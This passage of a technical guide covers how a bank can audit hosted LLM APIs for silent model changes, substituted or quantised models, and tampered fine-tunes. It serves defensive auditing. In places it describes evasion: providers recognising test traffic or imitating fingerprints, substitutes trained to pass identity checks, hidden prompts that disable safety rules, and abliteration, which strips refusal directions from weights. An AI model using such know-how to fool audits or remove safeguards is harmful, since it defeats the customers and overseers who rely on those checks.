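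The variation comes from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The token probabilities computed for the bank's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the software picks.

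Thinking Machines also wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. A bank that hosts its own model could accept the slowdown and compare answers exactly. An API customer can't do this unless the provider offers these routines.

Providers also spread requests over many machines. When Ristea and Mavroudis collected OpenAI's configuration fingerprints, the most common value made up at most 18.8% of the responses under any model name. An outside test must not count this variation as a change of model. The bank therefore needs many answers from each period and a way to judge whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

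### Tracking logprobs

Rerunning a benchmark every few hours would detect a change, but it is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five APIs four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) proposes a much cheaper test, which sends the prompt "x" and requests one token of output along with the log probabilities of the most probable tokens. Providers that support this return between 5 and 20 log probabilities.

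To compare March with June, the bank would do the following:

1. Collect the same number of responses in each period, for example ten.
2. List every token that appears in any of the 20 responses. If a response omits a token, assign it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob separately for March and June.
4. Compute the test statistic, S = (1/n) × Σ |March average − June average|, where n is the number of tokens on the list.
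5. Shuffle the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten, and recompute S. Repeat this many thousands of times.

The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "March" and "June" are arbitrary, and the real S should look like the values of S computed after shuffling the labels. The p-value is the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the real one.

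Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 in March, and −0.55, −1.30 and −3.05 in June. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, so their average, S, is 0.20. If 4 of 100,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.20, the p-value is 0.004%, which is strong evidence of a change.

Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal a change in how it answers questions about bank fees. Fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its output probabilities for almost any prompt. Replacing "x" with a 33-token prompt improved the AUROC by only about one percentage point.

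Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. The benchmark makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, training an adapter, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Each kind of change ranges from tiny to severe. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mixed the test prompts with other traffic to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

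| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on one request per prompt each hour at GPT-4.1's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At that rate, each hourly test has to reuse responses from earlier hours. Collecting ten new responses every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

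Logprob tracking's advantage over the algebra questions is less certain in accuracy than in cost, because the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap (0.864 to 0.958, against 0.802 to 0.944). The gap is clearer for small changes. Logprob tracking reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be deleted. Logprob tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting adapters, which alter a model much less. In one model, a step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

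Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They could not tell which endpoints had really changed, so they used a strict alarm rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24, and they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would miss many of the subtle changes in TinyChange. It could also miss a gradual rollout, because each day would look much like the one before. The bank should also compare new responses with its March baseline.

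Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 a year for each endpoint they tracked. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because their files are published. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier alarms, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The 37 changes are probably real, but the providers have not confirmed them.

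The method's main limitation is that most APIs don't return logprobs. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did. Access can also disappear. Starting in September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter had to allow at least 16 tokens of output, which makes each test more expensive.

### Watching for a tie to break

For APIs that return only text, Chauvin and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely next token, because a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie.

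Before computing probabilities, a model gives every token a score. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by *d*, the chance of getting the leading one at temperature *T* is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

In an exact tie, *d* is 0 and each token has a 50% chance of being chosen. If a small update raises one token's score by 0.01, its chance rises to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which would take a huge number of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its chance rises to 99.995%. Where one token already led by a wide margin, it would be chosen every time both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, for small changes, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit at a tie and falls to zero elsewhere as the temperature approaches zero.

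Exact ties between token scores should almost never occur, but models store scores with limited precision, which rounds some of them to the same value. Rounding noise from the server can also determine which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. The noise that prevents an exact comparison of answers therefore helps reveal the prompts that produce these ties and near-ties.

The procedure has a search stage and a monitoring stage:

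1. At approval, send many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these prompts and send each one 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later test, send each of the five prompts three more times and compare the proportions with the record.

Trying each prompt three times misses a quarter of true 50/50 ties, because all three outputs match by chance with probability (1/2)². Moving on to a new prompt still takes fewer requests per tie found than making a fourth attempt, unless more than 75% of all prompts are ties.

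Suppose the bank found a 50/50 tie in March and sends the same prompt ten times in June. If the model has not changed, the first answer can be either token, and each of the other nine has a one-in-two chance of matching it. The probability of ten identical answers is then (1/2)⁹, or one in 512. In a single test, that result would be good evidence of a change, but a bank that ran the test every hour would get about 17 false alarms a year. Requiring fourteen identical answers would reduce this to about one.

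The calculation assumes the tie splits evenly. If the March record shows a 70/30 split, ten identical answers occur by chance about once in 35 trials, so the bank needs to use the proportions it recorded. It should also spread the requests over time, because requests that arrive together may be processed in the same batch and rounded the same way.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best alternative that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Sending five prompts ten times each detected more changes than sending one prompt 50 times.

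Chauvin and colleagues looked for ties on 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one tie on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000.

Reasoning models are harder to test. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a request for one token may return nothing. The researchers switched reasoning off where they could. On other endpoints they allowed up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and read the first word of it, which made every request more expensive. Including these endpoints raised the share with a tie to only 78%. Two endpoints on Amazon's service hid the reasoning, so the method couldn't work there. It also doesn't suit GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't support custom temperatures.

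In an earlier, separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected a Mistral model to a larger one. The researchers counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days, so the trial would have missed a fault that the provider fixed over a weekend.

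The bank should use exactly the same temperature in March and June. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at temperature zero than just above it, and nobody has explained why. After confirming a change, the bank also has to search for new ties, since the old ones may no longer exist.

### Sampling ordinary answers

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends the same fixed set of prompts to every endpoint, 800 requests in all. It converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar tokens get similar lists. Together, these lists form a fingerprint of the endpoint's behaviour. The method requires neither logprobs nor a search for ties.

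The system compares two fingerprints by their energy distance. For each prompt, this is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one, minus the average distance between two old answers, minus the average distance between two new ones. If the old and new answers follow the same distribution, the result is close to zero. The system sums the results over all prompts and uses a permutation test to convert the total into a p-value. It then accumulates evidence from successive fingerprints until the evidence passes a threshold.

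Leshin and colleagues tested the system on five changes to models they hosted themselves. It detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different inference software or 8-bit quantisation with the first fingerprint after the change. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. They saw no false alarms, but the trial was too small to establish how many would occur in a year.

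In December 2025, the system flagged a change in a live endpoint at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A month earlier, almost every fingerprint of a Kimi model hosted by DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while the same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable. Alarms are of little use to customers of an endpoint that varies so much, although the variation may be a reason to choose another host.

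| | Logprob tracking | B3IT | Stability Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the API must offer | Logprobs | A very low temperature and a visible first token | Ordinary answers |
| Preparation | Collect reference responses | Find ties, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests, and sample them | Collect one fingerprint |
| New requests per test | 1 to 10 | 15 | 800 |
| Reasoning models | Only if they return logprobs for the first token | Often difficult | Works, but the customer pays for the reasoning |

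Nobody has compared all three methods on the same set of changes. For the bank, the choice will mostly depend on what its provider allows. Logprob tracking is the simplest where logprobs are available, and B3IT is a good second choice. With Stability Monitor's method, a fingerprint every four hours would take about 1.75 million requests a year, so the bank might prefer a daily fingerprint.

### Setting the alarm threshold

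Hourly testing at a 1% false positive rate produces about 88 false alarms a year. To reduce that to one, the bank needs a rate of 1/8,760, or about 0.011%. If it tests ten endpoints hourly and wants one false alarm a year among all of them, each test needs a rate of about 0.0011%. A daily test of one endpoint can use a rate of 0.27%, but it may take up to a day longer to reveal a change.

A lower threshold also requires more data. If a permutation test compares five responses with five, there are only 126 ways to split them, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.8%. Comparing ten with ten gives 92,378 ways, which is enough for a threshold of 0.011%. The software also has to try far more than 1,000 random splits, because 1,000 are too few to measure a p-value that small.

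The bank could instead keep the 1% threshold and repeat any failed test with new responses. Two independent tests would both fail by chance 0.01% of the time, or about 0.9 times a year. But a busy afternoon might affect both tests, so it makes sense to wait a few hours before the second one.

A month without false alarms is weak evidence that the threshold is right. If 720 hourly tests on an unchanged endpoint produce none, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or about 36 a year. The published AUROC scores are also a poor guide to how well the test detects changes at a false-alarm rate of 0.011%, or about one a year.

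*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, an established field of statistics that weighs false alarms against delay in detecting a change. Its methods combine evidence from many tests instead of judging each one separately. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains one of these methods, the e-detector, as a series of bets that cannot make money on average while nothing has changed. If the bank raises an alarm when the e-detector's score reaches 8,760, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 8,760 tests, or a year of hourly testing.

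For example, the bank could send a 50/50 prompt once an hour and bet on token A. Each hour it adds 1 to its score, then multiplies the total by 1.8 if the answer is A and by 0.2 if it is B. These factors average 1 while A and B are equally likely. If every answer becomes A, a score that starts at zero passes the threshold of 8,760 after 15 hours. The bank can also keep a score for token B and double both thresholds, which delays the alarm by about an hour.

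The guarantee assumes the bank knows the true proportions, but the bank has only estimated them from a sample. Zhou and colleagues show that the guarantee holds approximately if the reference sample is large enough, and 30 examples were enough in their experiments. The experiments used streams of real data, including notes from an AI system for doctors, and did not cover repeated prompts to an API.

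### What an alarm or a quiet period leaves open

An alarm shows that the endpoint's behaviour has probably changed, but not why. The cause may be a new model, a different processor or an edit to the provider's system prompt. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a minor change to the tokenizer.

The size of a detected change is also a poor guide to harm. A broken tie on the letter "x" may have no effect on answers about bank fees, while a small shift in the logprobs could accompany a serious loss of safety. The bank should respond to an alarm by rerunning its approval tests and investigating the cause.

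A fault may affect only some requests, so a quiet period doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. If the bank had sent 15 random test requests, there would have been an 89% chance that none of them reached those servers. A routine change to the routing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some customers had repeated problems while others had none.

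The same error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A test through one platform is therefore weak evidence about another. The bank should send its test requests through the same platform, region and account type that its chatbot uses.

Tests that check only the first token can also miss changes later in an answer. Another bug at Anthropic, for example, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A provider could shorten answers at busy times without changing how they begin. Short prompts don't test rules that apply only to long documents or sensitive topics, and they won't activate a backdoor unless they contain its trigger. If the bank sends "x" without its own system prompt, the test covers only the provider's part of the system.

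A provider that wants to hide a change could recognise the test requests and keep answering them with the old model. A constant stream of requests for the letter "x" is easy to recognise. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making test requests resemble normal traffic and sending them from different locations and accounts. This makes evasion harder but not impossible.

Change detection also cannot show that the endpoint was serving the right model in March. If a reseller substituted a cheaper model from the first day, there would be no change to detect. Other resellers may switch models so often that customers have no stable baseline to compare with. *KBF* (2026), which tests resellers' endpoints, leaves all three methods out of its experiments for this reason.

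## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A bank that has just bought access to an endpoint has no trusted earlier answers from it, so it has to compare the endpoint with the model the provider claims to serve. Asking the endpoint for its name helps little. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reply can't reveal a different size, version or quantisation. A provider can also use the system prompt to tell any model what to call itself.

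The comparison is easiest with an open-weight model, because the bank can download the weights, run them on a rented GPU and collect as many reference answers as it likes.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the basic method. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the endpoint and the reference copy. The distance between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which their text differs. The test combines these distances as Stability Monitor does.

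Suppose an endpoint answer and a reference answer differ at 40 positions on average, while two endpoint answers differ at 38 and two reference answers at 36. The statistic is 2 × 40 − 38 − 36 = 6, and a permutation test checks whether 6 is more than chance would explain.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been quantised or watermarked (made to leave a statistical pattern in their text), at a 5% false positive rate. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 deviated from the published weights. One company's version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar, which showed that an outsider could afford to check, though the results are too old to guide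 a choice of provider now.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), however, reports that the test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to the 5% expected by chance. It also reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The rank-based uniformity test, from Zhu and colleagues, needs only one paid answer per prompt:

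1. Choose 100 ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Send each prompt once to the API and 100 times to the reference copy.
3. Score every answer with the reference model. At each position, list the possible next tokens from most to least probable and note where the actual token comes. The score is the average logarithm of these positions.
4. For each prompt, calculate the share of reference answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
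5. Test whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank. A different model tends to use tokens that the reference model rarely picks, which pushes the shares towards 1.

To measure unevenness, the auditor sorts the *n* shares from lowest to highest and computes

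ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is the *i*th share. With only four prompts, perfectly even shares would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. Values above about 0.46 arise by chance roughly 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on models with 2 to 11 billion parameters and varied the share of requests that went to an altered model. The table gives the detection rate averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, so even an excellent test would score somewhat below 100%.

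| Change to the model | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation | 39 to 64% | 21 to 63% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 5 to 13% | 4 to 16% |
| Hidden system prompt that disables safety rules | 86 to 90% | 75 to 82% |

For two of the three models, the rank-based test was no better than chance at detecting 8-bit quantisation. It did detect when a model had been fine-tuned for a single pass over 500 examples, and it was the best of three methods at recognising a completely different model.

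On live endpoints, Model Equality Testing flagged a small Llama model in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face in every trial, because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%. An auditor should therefore read some raw answers before trusting any measured distance between sets of answers.

### When an honest provider fails the test

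Both tests compare the endpoint with one reference setup, but an honest provider may run the same weights with a different temperature, a penalty for repeated words or an extra system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) found that provider-side system prompts alone caused text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. Its alternative test compares which tools a model selects for a task, and it rejected all 630 mismatched pairs of models in the paper's experiments.

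The choice of tool also depends on the service's settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published methods, including AgentProv, on honest services running Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations taken from the model's documentation and common practice. Every method wrongly flagged an honest service in at least one configuration. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test flagged every service that had switched reasoning off.

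Collecting more answers makes false accusations more common. When Lu and colleagues used their own measurements to compare honest services with a single default setup, quadrupling the size of the audit raised the rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%. An honest service may use settings other than the default, and a larger sample makes the resulting difference in behaviour easier to detect. Ignoring small differences doesn't work either, because three permitted configurations moved the model's behaviour further from the default than did three altered versions of the weights, one of them a 4-bit copy.

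The solution is to list the settings an honest provider might use and accuse the provider only if none of them explains the answers. Gao and colleagues had already done this on a small scale by accepting either 16-bit or 32-bit weights. Two systems from late 2026 cover many more settings.

The first, from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, relies on a difference between honest settings and partial substitution. A change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds a few unusual ones. The method has three steps:

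1. Run each answer through the claimed model and measure how improbable its tokens are. Subtract the value expected for a typical answer and divide by the standard deviation. If the total is 35, the expected total 20 and the standard deviation 4, the answer's score is 15/4 = 3.75.
2. Find the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that all the answers share.
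3. Count the answers that still score above 3. Raise an alarm if there are more than the claimed model would produce in 95% of honest audits under any setting on the list.

The lists had 16 to 19 settings. On 26 endpoints that served the model they named, but with unknown settings, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The next table shows detection rates for 200 requests with default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

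| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of requests replaced | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller sibling, Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Sibling, Gemma-4-26B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

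The fourth row shows a serious gap, because an old release is an obvious substitute for a provider to serve. Increasing the number of requests to 400 didn't help. With answers of at most 30 tokens, the method detected 10% replacement by the same release in 42% of audits. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, adjusted to allow the same list of settings, detected no 10% replacement in the short-answer trials. Mei and colleagues replaced at most a quarter of the requests, so their results don't show how well the method detects complete replacement.

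CertClaim is for coding agents and uses a list of permitted settings called a deployment contract. The auditor runs coding tasks under every permitted setting, then runs similar tasks through the service and compares the agent's sequence of actions, its usage and its answers to separate test prompts. A provider passes only if all this evidence is consistent with a single setting. Without this rule, a 4-bit copy might pass by matching one setting in how it works through a task and another in its choice of words, although no honest service would behave like that.

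Across 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks, CertClaim had an average AUROC of 0.992 and detected 97% of substitutes at a 1% false positive rate. None of the six older methods averaged above 0.77. The observed false accusation rate was statistically consistent with the 5% limit in all 18 cases, although it reached 7.1% in one. CertClaim was worst at detecting merged models, with an AUROC of 0.877. Mixing a little of an older release into the claimed model changed its behaviour less than the permitted settings did.

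The result of either method depends on which model versions and settings the auditor permits. Lu and colleagues allowed 8-bit versions of two Qwen models but counted a 4-bit version as a substitute, and a customer could reasonably decide otherwise. In 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. The bank should therefore agree with the provider on the permitted settings before testing.

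### Fingerprints from one-word answers

A cheaper test relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly, with different models favoring different answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things such as a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

The full test has ten such questions in four languages. For each question, it compares how often the endpoint and a trusted copy give each answer, and scores the difference from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no answers in common). The distance between the two fingerprints is the average of these scores. The median distance was 0.140 between two samples from the same model and 0.463 between different models.

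With all 40 prompts, Bruckner could set the threshold so that 7.3% of genuine models failed and 7.3% of wrong ones passed. With 16 prompts asked 15 times each, both rates were 9.5%. Those 240 requests cost between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents.

A 7.3% error rate is good enough for screening but not for accusing a provider. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. The test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 that serve the right model, so only 40% of the flagged endpoints would be serving the wrong one. The AUROC also fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the trusted copy ran at a different provider. Bruckner left out models that don't let customers switch off reasoning, including some leading ones.

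In the census, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model. That is about the distance expected between two samples from the same model. Bruckner presents such results as statistical findings that others can check, not as evidence of fraud.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can save money with less risk of detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts a random 5% of them, the bank again needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer from the substitute, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

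The bank still has to recognise the substitute's answer. If half of the substitute's answers look unusual, each request has a 2.5% chance of producing a recognisable one, and the bank needs 119 requests. If only a tenth look unusual, it needs 598.

The approved model's answers sometimes look unusual too. If 1% of them do, an honest provider has a 70% chance of producing at least one in 119 requests, so the bank needs to count unusual answers instead of reacting to the first. Suppose it sends 390 requests and raises an alarm at eight unusual answers. If half of the substitute's answers look unusual, the bank will catch a provider that substitutes on 5% of requests about 96% of the time, and will falsely flag an honest provider about 5% of the time. It would need only 59 requests if it could recognize every substituted answer with certainty.

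*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) measured how the number of requests needed to detect a substitute model changes with the share of requests sent to it. Its system, IRIS, prompts the API for random numbers and strings and estimates in advance how many requests an audit needs. For a typical pair of distinguishable commercial models, IRIS reached an AUROC of 0.95 with about 64 requests when 5% went to the substitute, and about 32 when 10% did. For closely related models, halving the substitute's share can quadruple the number of requests needed instead of doubling it.

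In a stricter trial with 80 requests, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms. This result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, which were too similar to tell apart. IRIS estimated the share replaced to within about four percentage points for substitutes it had already sampled, which would help a bank seeking a refund.

These calculations assume that the provider picks at random which requests to send to a different model. A provider that switches models only at busy times could pass any number of tests run at quiet times, so the bank should spread its requests over several days and include its busiest hours.

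### Closed models

Nobody outside the developer can run a reference copy of a closed model, but if the bank buys access through a reseller or a cloud platform, it can use the developer's own API as the reference. CertClaim separated five closed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, from their substitutes with an AUROC of 1.000. Lu and colleagues reached these models through a commercial gateway, so the experiment shows that the method can tell the models apart, but it doesn't show that the gateway served the genuine ones.

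A fingerprint that the bank or an auditor collected earlier can serve as the reference if the developer's API is no longer available. It must come from a source the bank trusted at the time, and it goes out of date whenever the developer updates the model. A dishonest reseller may also imitate it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a fine-tuned weaker model passed for a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

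Another approach uses the short summaries of reasoning that some services show with their answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose SUMMARK in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. An auditor chooses a secret set of tokens for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small adapter that makes the model use these tokens more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts these tokens in a summary to check whether it came from the model the provider names.

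In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SUMMARK detected 97.5 to 100% of substitutions on average at a 1% false positive rate. Translating the summaries into a second language and back reduced the detection rate to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the genuine summaries passed 62.9% of the time.

The bank can't set this up alone, because the auditor needs access to the model beforehand and the provider has to run the adapter. The summaries that services return today contain no such mark. Even a perfect result would verify only which model wrote the summary, since the provider could use a cheaper one for the answer.

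If the bank buys directly from the developer, it has no independent reference. Logprob tracking and B3IT compare the API only with its own earlier behavior, so the bank still needs the developer's written commitment or, better, an attestation that covers the weights.

### Carrying out the test and reporting it

For an open-weight model at a new provider, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the claim.** Write down the exact release, the lowest acceptable precision and the other settings the provider may use, and ask the provider to confirm them.
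2. **Collect reference answers.** Run the published weights under every permitted setting. For a closed model from a reseller, use the developer's API on the same days.
3. **Fix the test in advance.** Choose the smallest share of replaced requests worth detecting, then the number of requests and the threshold. Changing them after seeing the results would invalidate the error rates.
4. **Try it on known models.** Test a second honest server, which should pass, and a likely substitute such as the previous release, which should fail.
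5. **Send realistic requests.** Use customers' real questions with personal details removed. In the CertClaim experiments, a simple classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits made from invented tasks, but at most 1.1% of those made from real software issues.
6. **Repeat a failed test.** Look for formatting differences, collect new answers, and ask the provider about its settings before drawing a conclusion.

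The single-token test is a cheap first screen. API-TAIL is probably the best second step for a chatbot if the bank suspects partial substitution, and CertClaim is the better choice for a coding agent.

The report of a failed test should state what the bank compared and leave the cause open. For example, with invented results:

Between 3 and 7 June, we sent 200 requests to the provider's Qwen3.8-27B endpoint. Fourteen answers were highly unusual for the published weights. Our limit was five. When we audited the published weights themselves, at least 95% of audits stayed within that limit under each of the 19 settings we tried. A second test of the endpoint with new prompts gave a similar result. The endpoint probably uses a different model for some requests, or a setting we did not try. We cannot tell which, and we have asked the provider to explain.

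A report of a passed test needs the same care, because it is easy to read as a certificate:

> We found no evidence of substitution. In published trials, a test of this size nearly always detected a different model family answering 10% of requests, but sometimes missed the previous release entirely. The result applies to our account and region on these dates, and does not verify the provider's files.

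## Comparing a model's internals with a trusted reference

Suppose the bank hires a contractor in July to fine-tune its approved model on customer chats. The new weights won't match the hashes in the baseline, so the bank needs another way to check whether the contractor changed anything else, for example by weakening the model's refusals or planting a backdoor.

Researchers call comparing the internals of two models model diffing. Most methods require the weights of both the approved model (the reference) and the contractor's model (the candidate). The bank has both sets of weights if it hosts the model itself. A provider that hosts the model may give the bank different files from the ones it serves. With a closed model, only the developer has the weights. Searching for hidden behaviour without a reference is harder and uses different methods.

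### What a weight difference shows

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its matrices and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists, called activations, depend on the text the model is reading, while the weights stay the same.

Subtracting a matrix in the reference from the same matrix in the candidate gives the weight difference, ΔW. Here is an example with only four weights:

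| | Reference | Candidate | Difference (ΔW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Second row | 0.3, 2.0 | 0.4, 2.2 | 0.1, 0.2 |

For an input (a, b), the difference adds (0.2a + 0.4b, 0.1a + 0.2b), or (a + 2b) × (0.2, 0.1), to the output. All four weights have changed, but the change can move the output only parallel to (0.2, 0.1). The distance it moves depends on a single feature of the input, a + 2b.

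Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits any matrix into pieces like this one, each with an input pattern, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. The difference in the table has singular values of 0.5 and 0, so it consists of one piece. A difference with rows (0.3, 0) and (0, −0.4) has singular values of 0.4 and 0.3. The squared singular values add up to 0.25 in both cases, so the two changes are equally large. The strongest piece accounts for all of that total in the first case and 64% of it (0.16/0.25) in the second.

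A weight difference made up of only a few pieces is called low-rank. In a matrix with thousands of rows, a low-rank difference suggests a narrow edit, because full fine-tuning can spread its changes over many directions. It doesn't show what the edit was for, since adapters are low-rank by design, whatever they were trained to do. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) found that the weight difference from a safety edit that restored a model's refusals was just as concentrated as those from edits that remove refusals.

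The size of the difference is even weaker evidence of its purpose. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. In a pilot with six adapters, measures of size separated the two kinds worse than chance, while measures of shape separated them perfectly. But a classifier trained on such adapters failed completely on adapters made by a different technique. It rated all of them healthier than the harmful ones in its training data, although models using them could no longer produce coherent text.

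A more direct way to find the purpose is to compare ΔW with differences whose purpose is already known. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned copies of a model to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight differences of the harmful copies (C) and of the harmless ones (N), and looked for the mixture of the two averages that best fits an unknown difference:

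ΔW ≈ c × C + n × N, with a score of c / (c + n).

If the best fit has c = 0.2 and n = 0.6, the score is 0.25. The score marks a position between two reference points, so it does not mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

One test used pairs of models trained on the same harmful prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse. The score separated the compliant models from the refusing ones with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the size of the difference and 0.57 and 0.68 for two measures of its shape. An auditor needs four to eight reference fine-tunes of each kind for every base model. Bao and colleagues trained the test models themselves, so the method may work less well on models trained by others.

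### An audit for removed refusals

Many models on public hubs are copies of well-known models, altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey that found 8,608 such repositories on Hugging Face. The altered models complied with 74 to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. A common technique, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's activations most closely associated with refusing and removes it from the weights.

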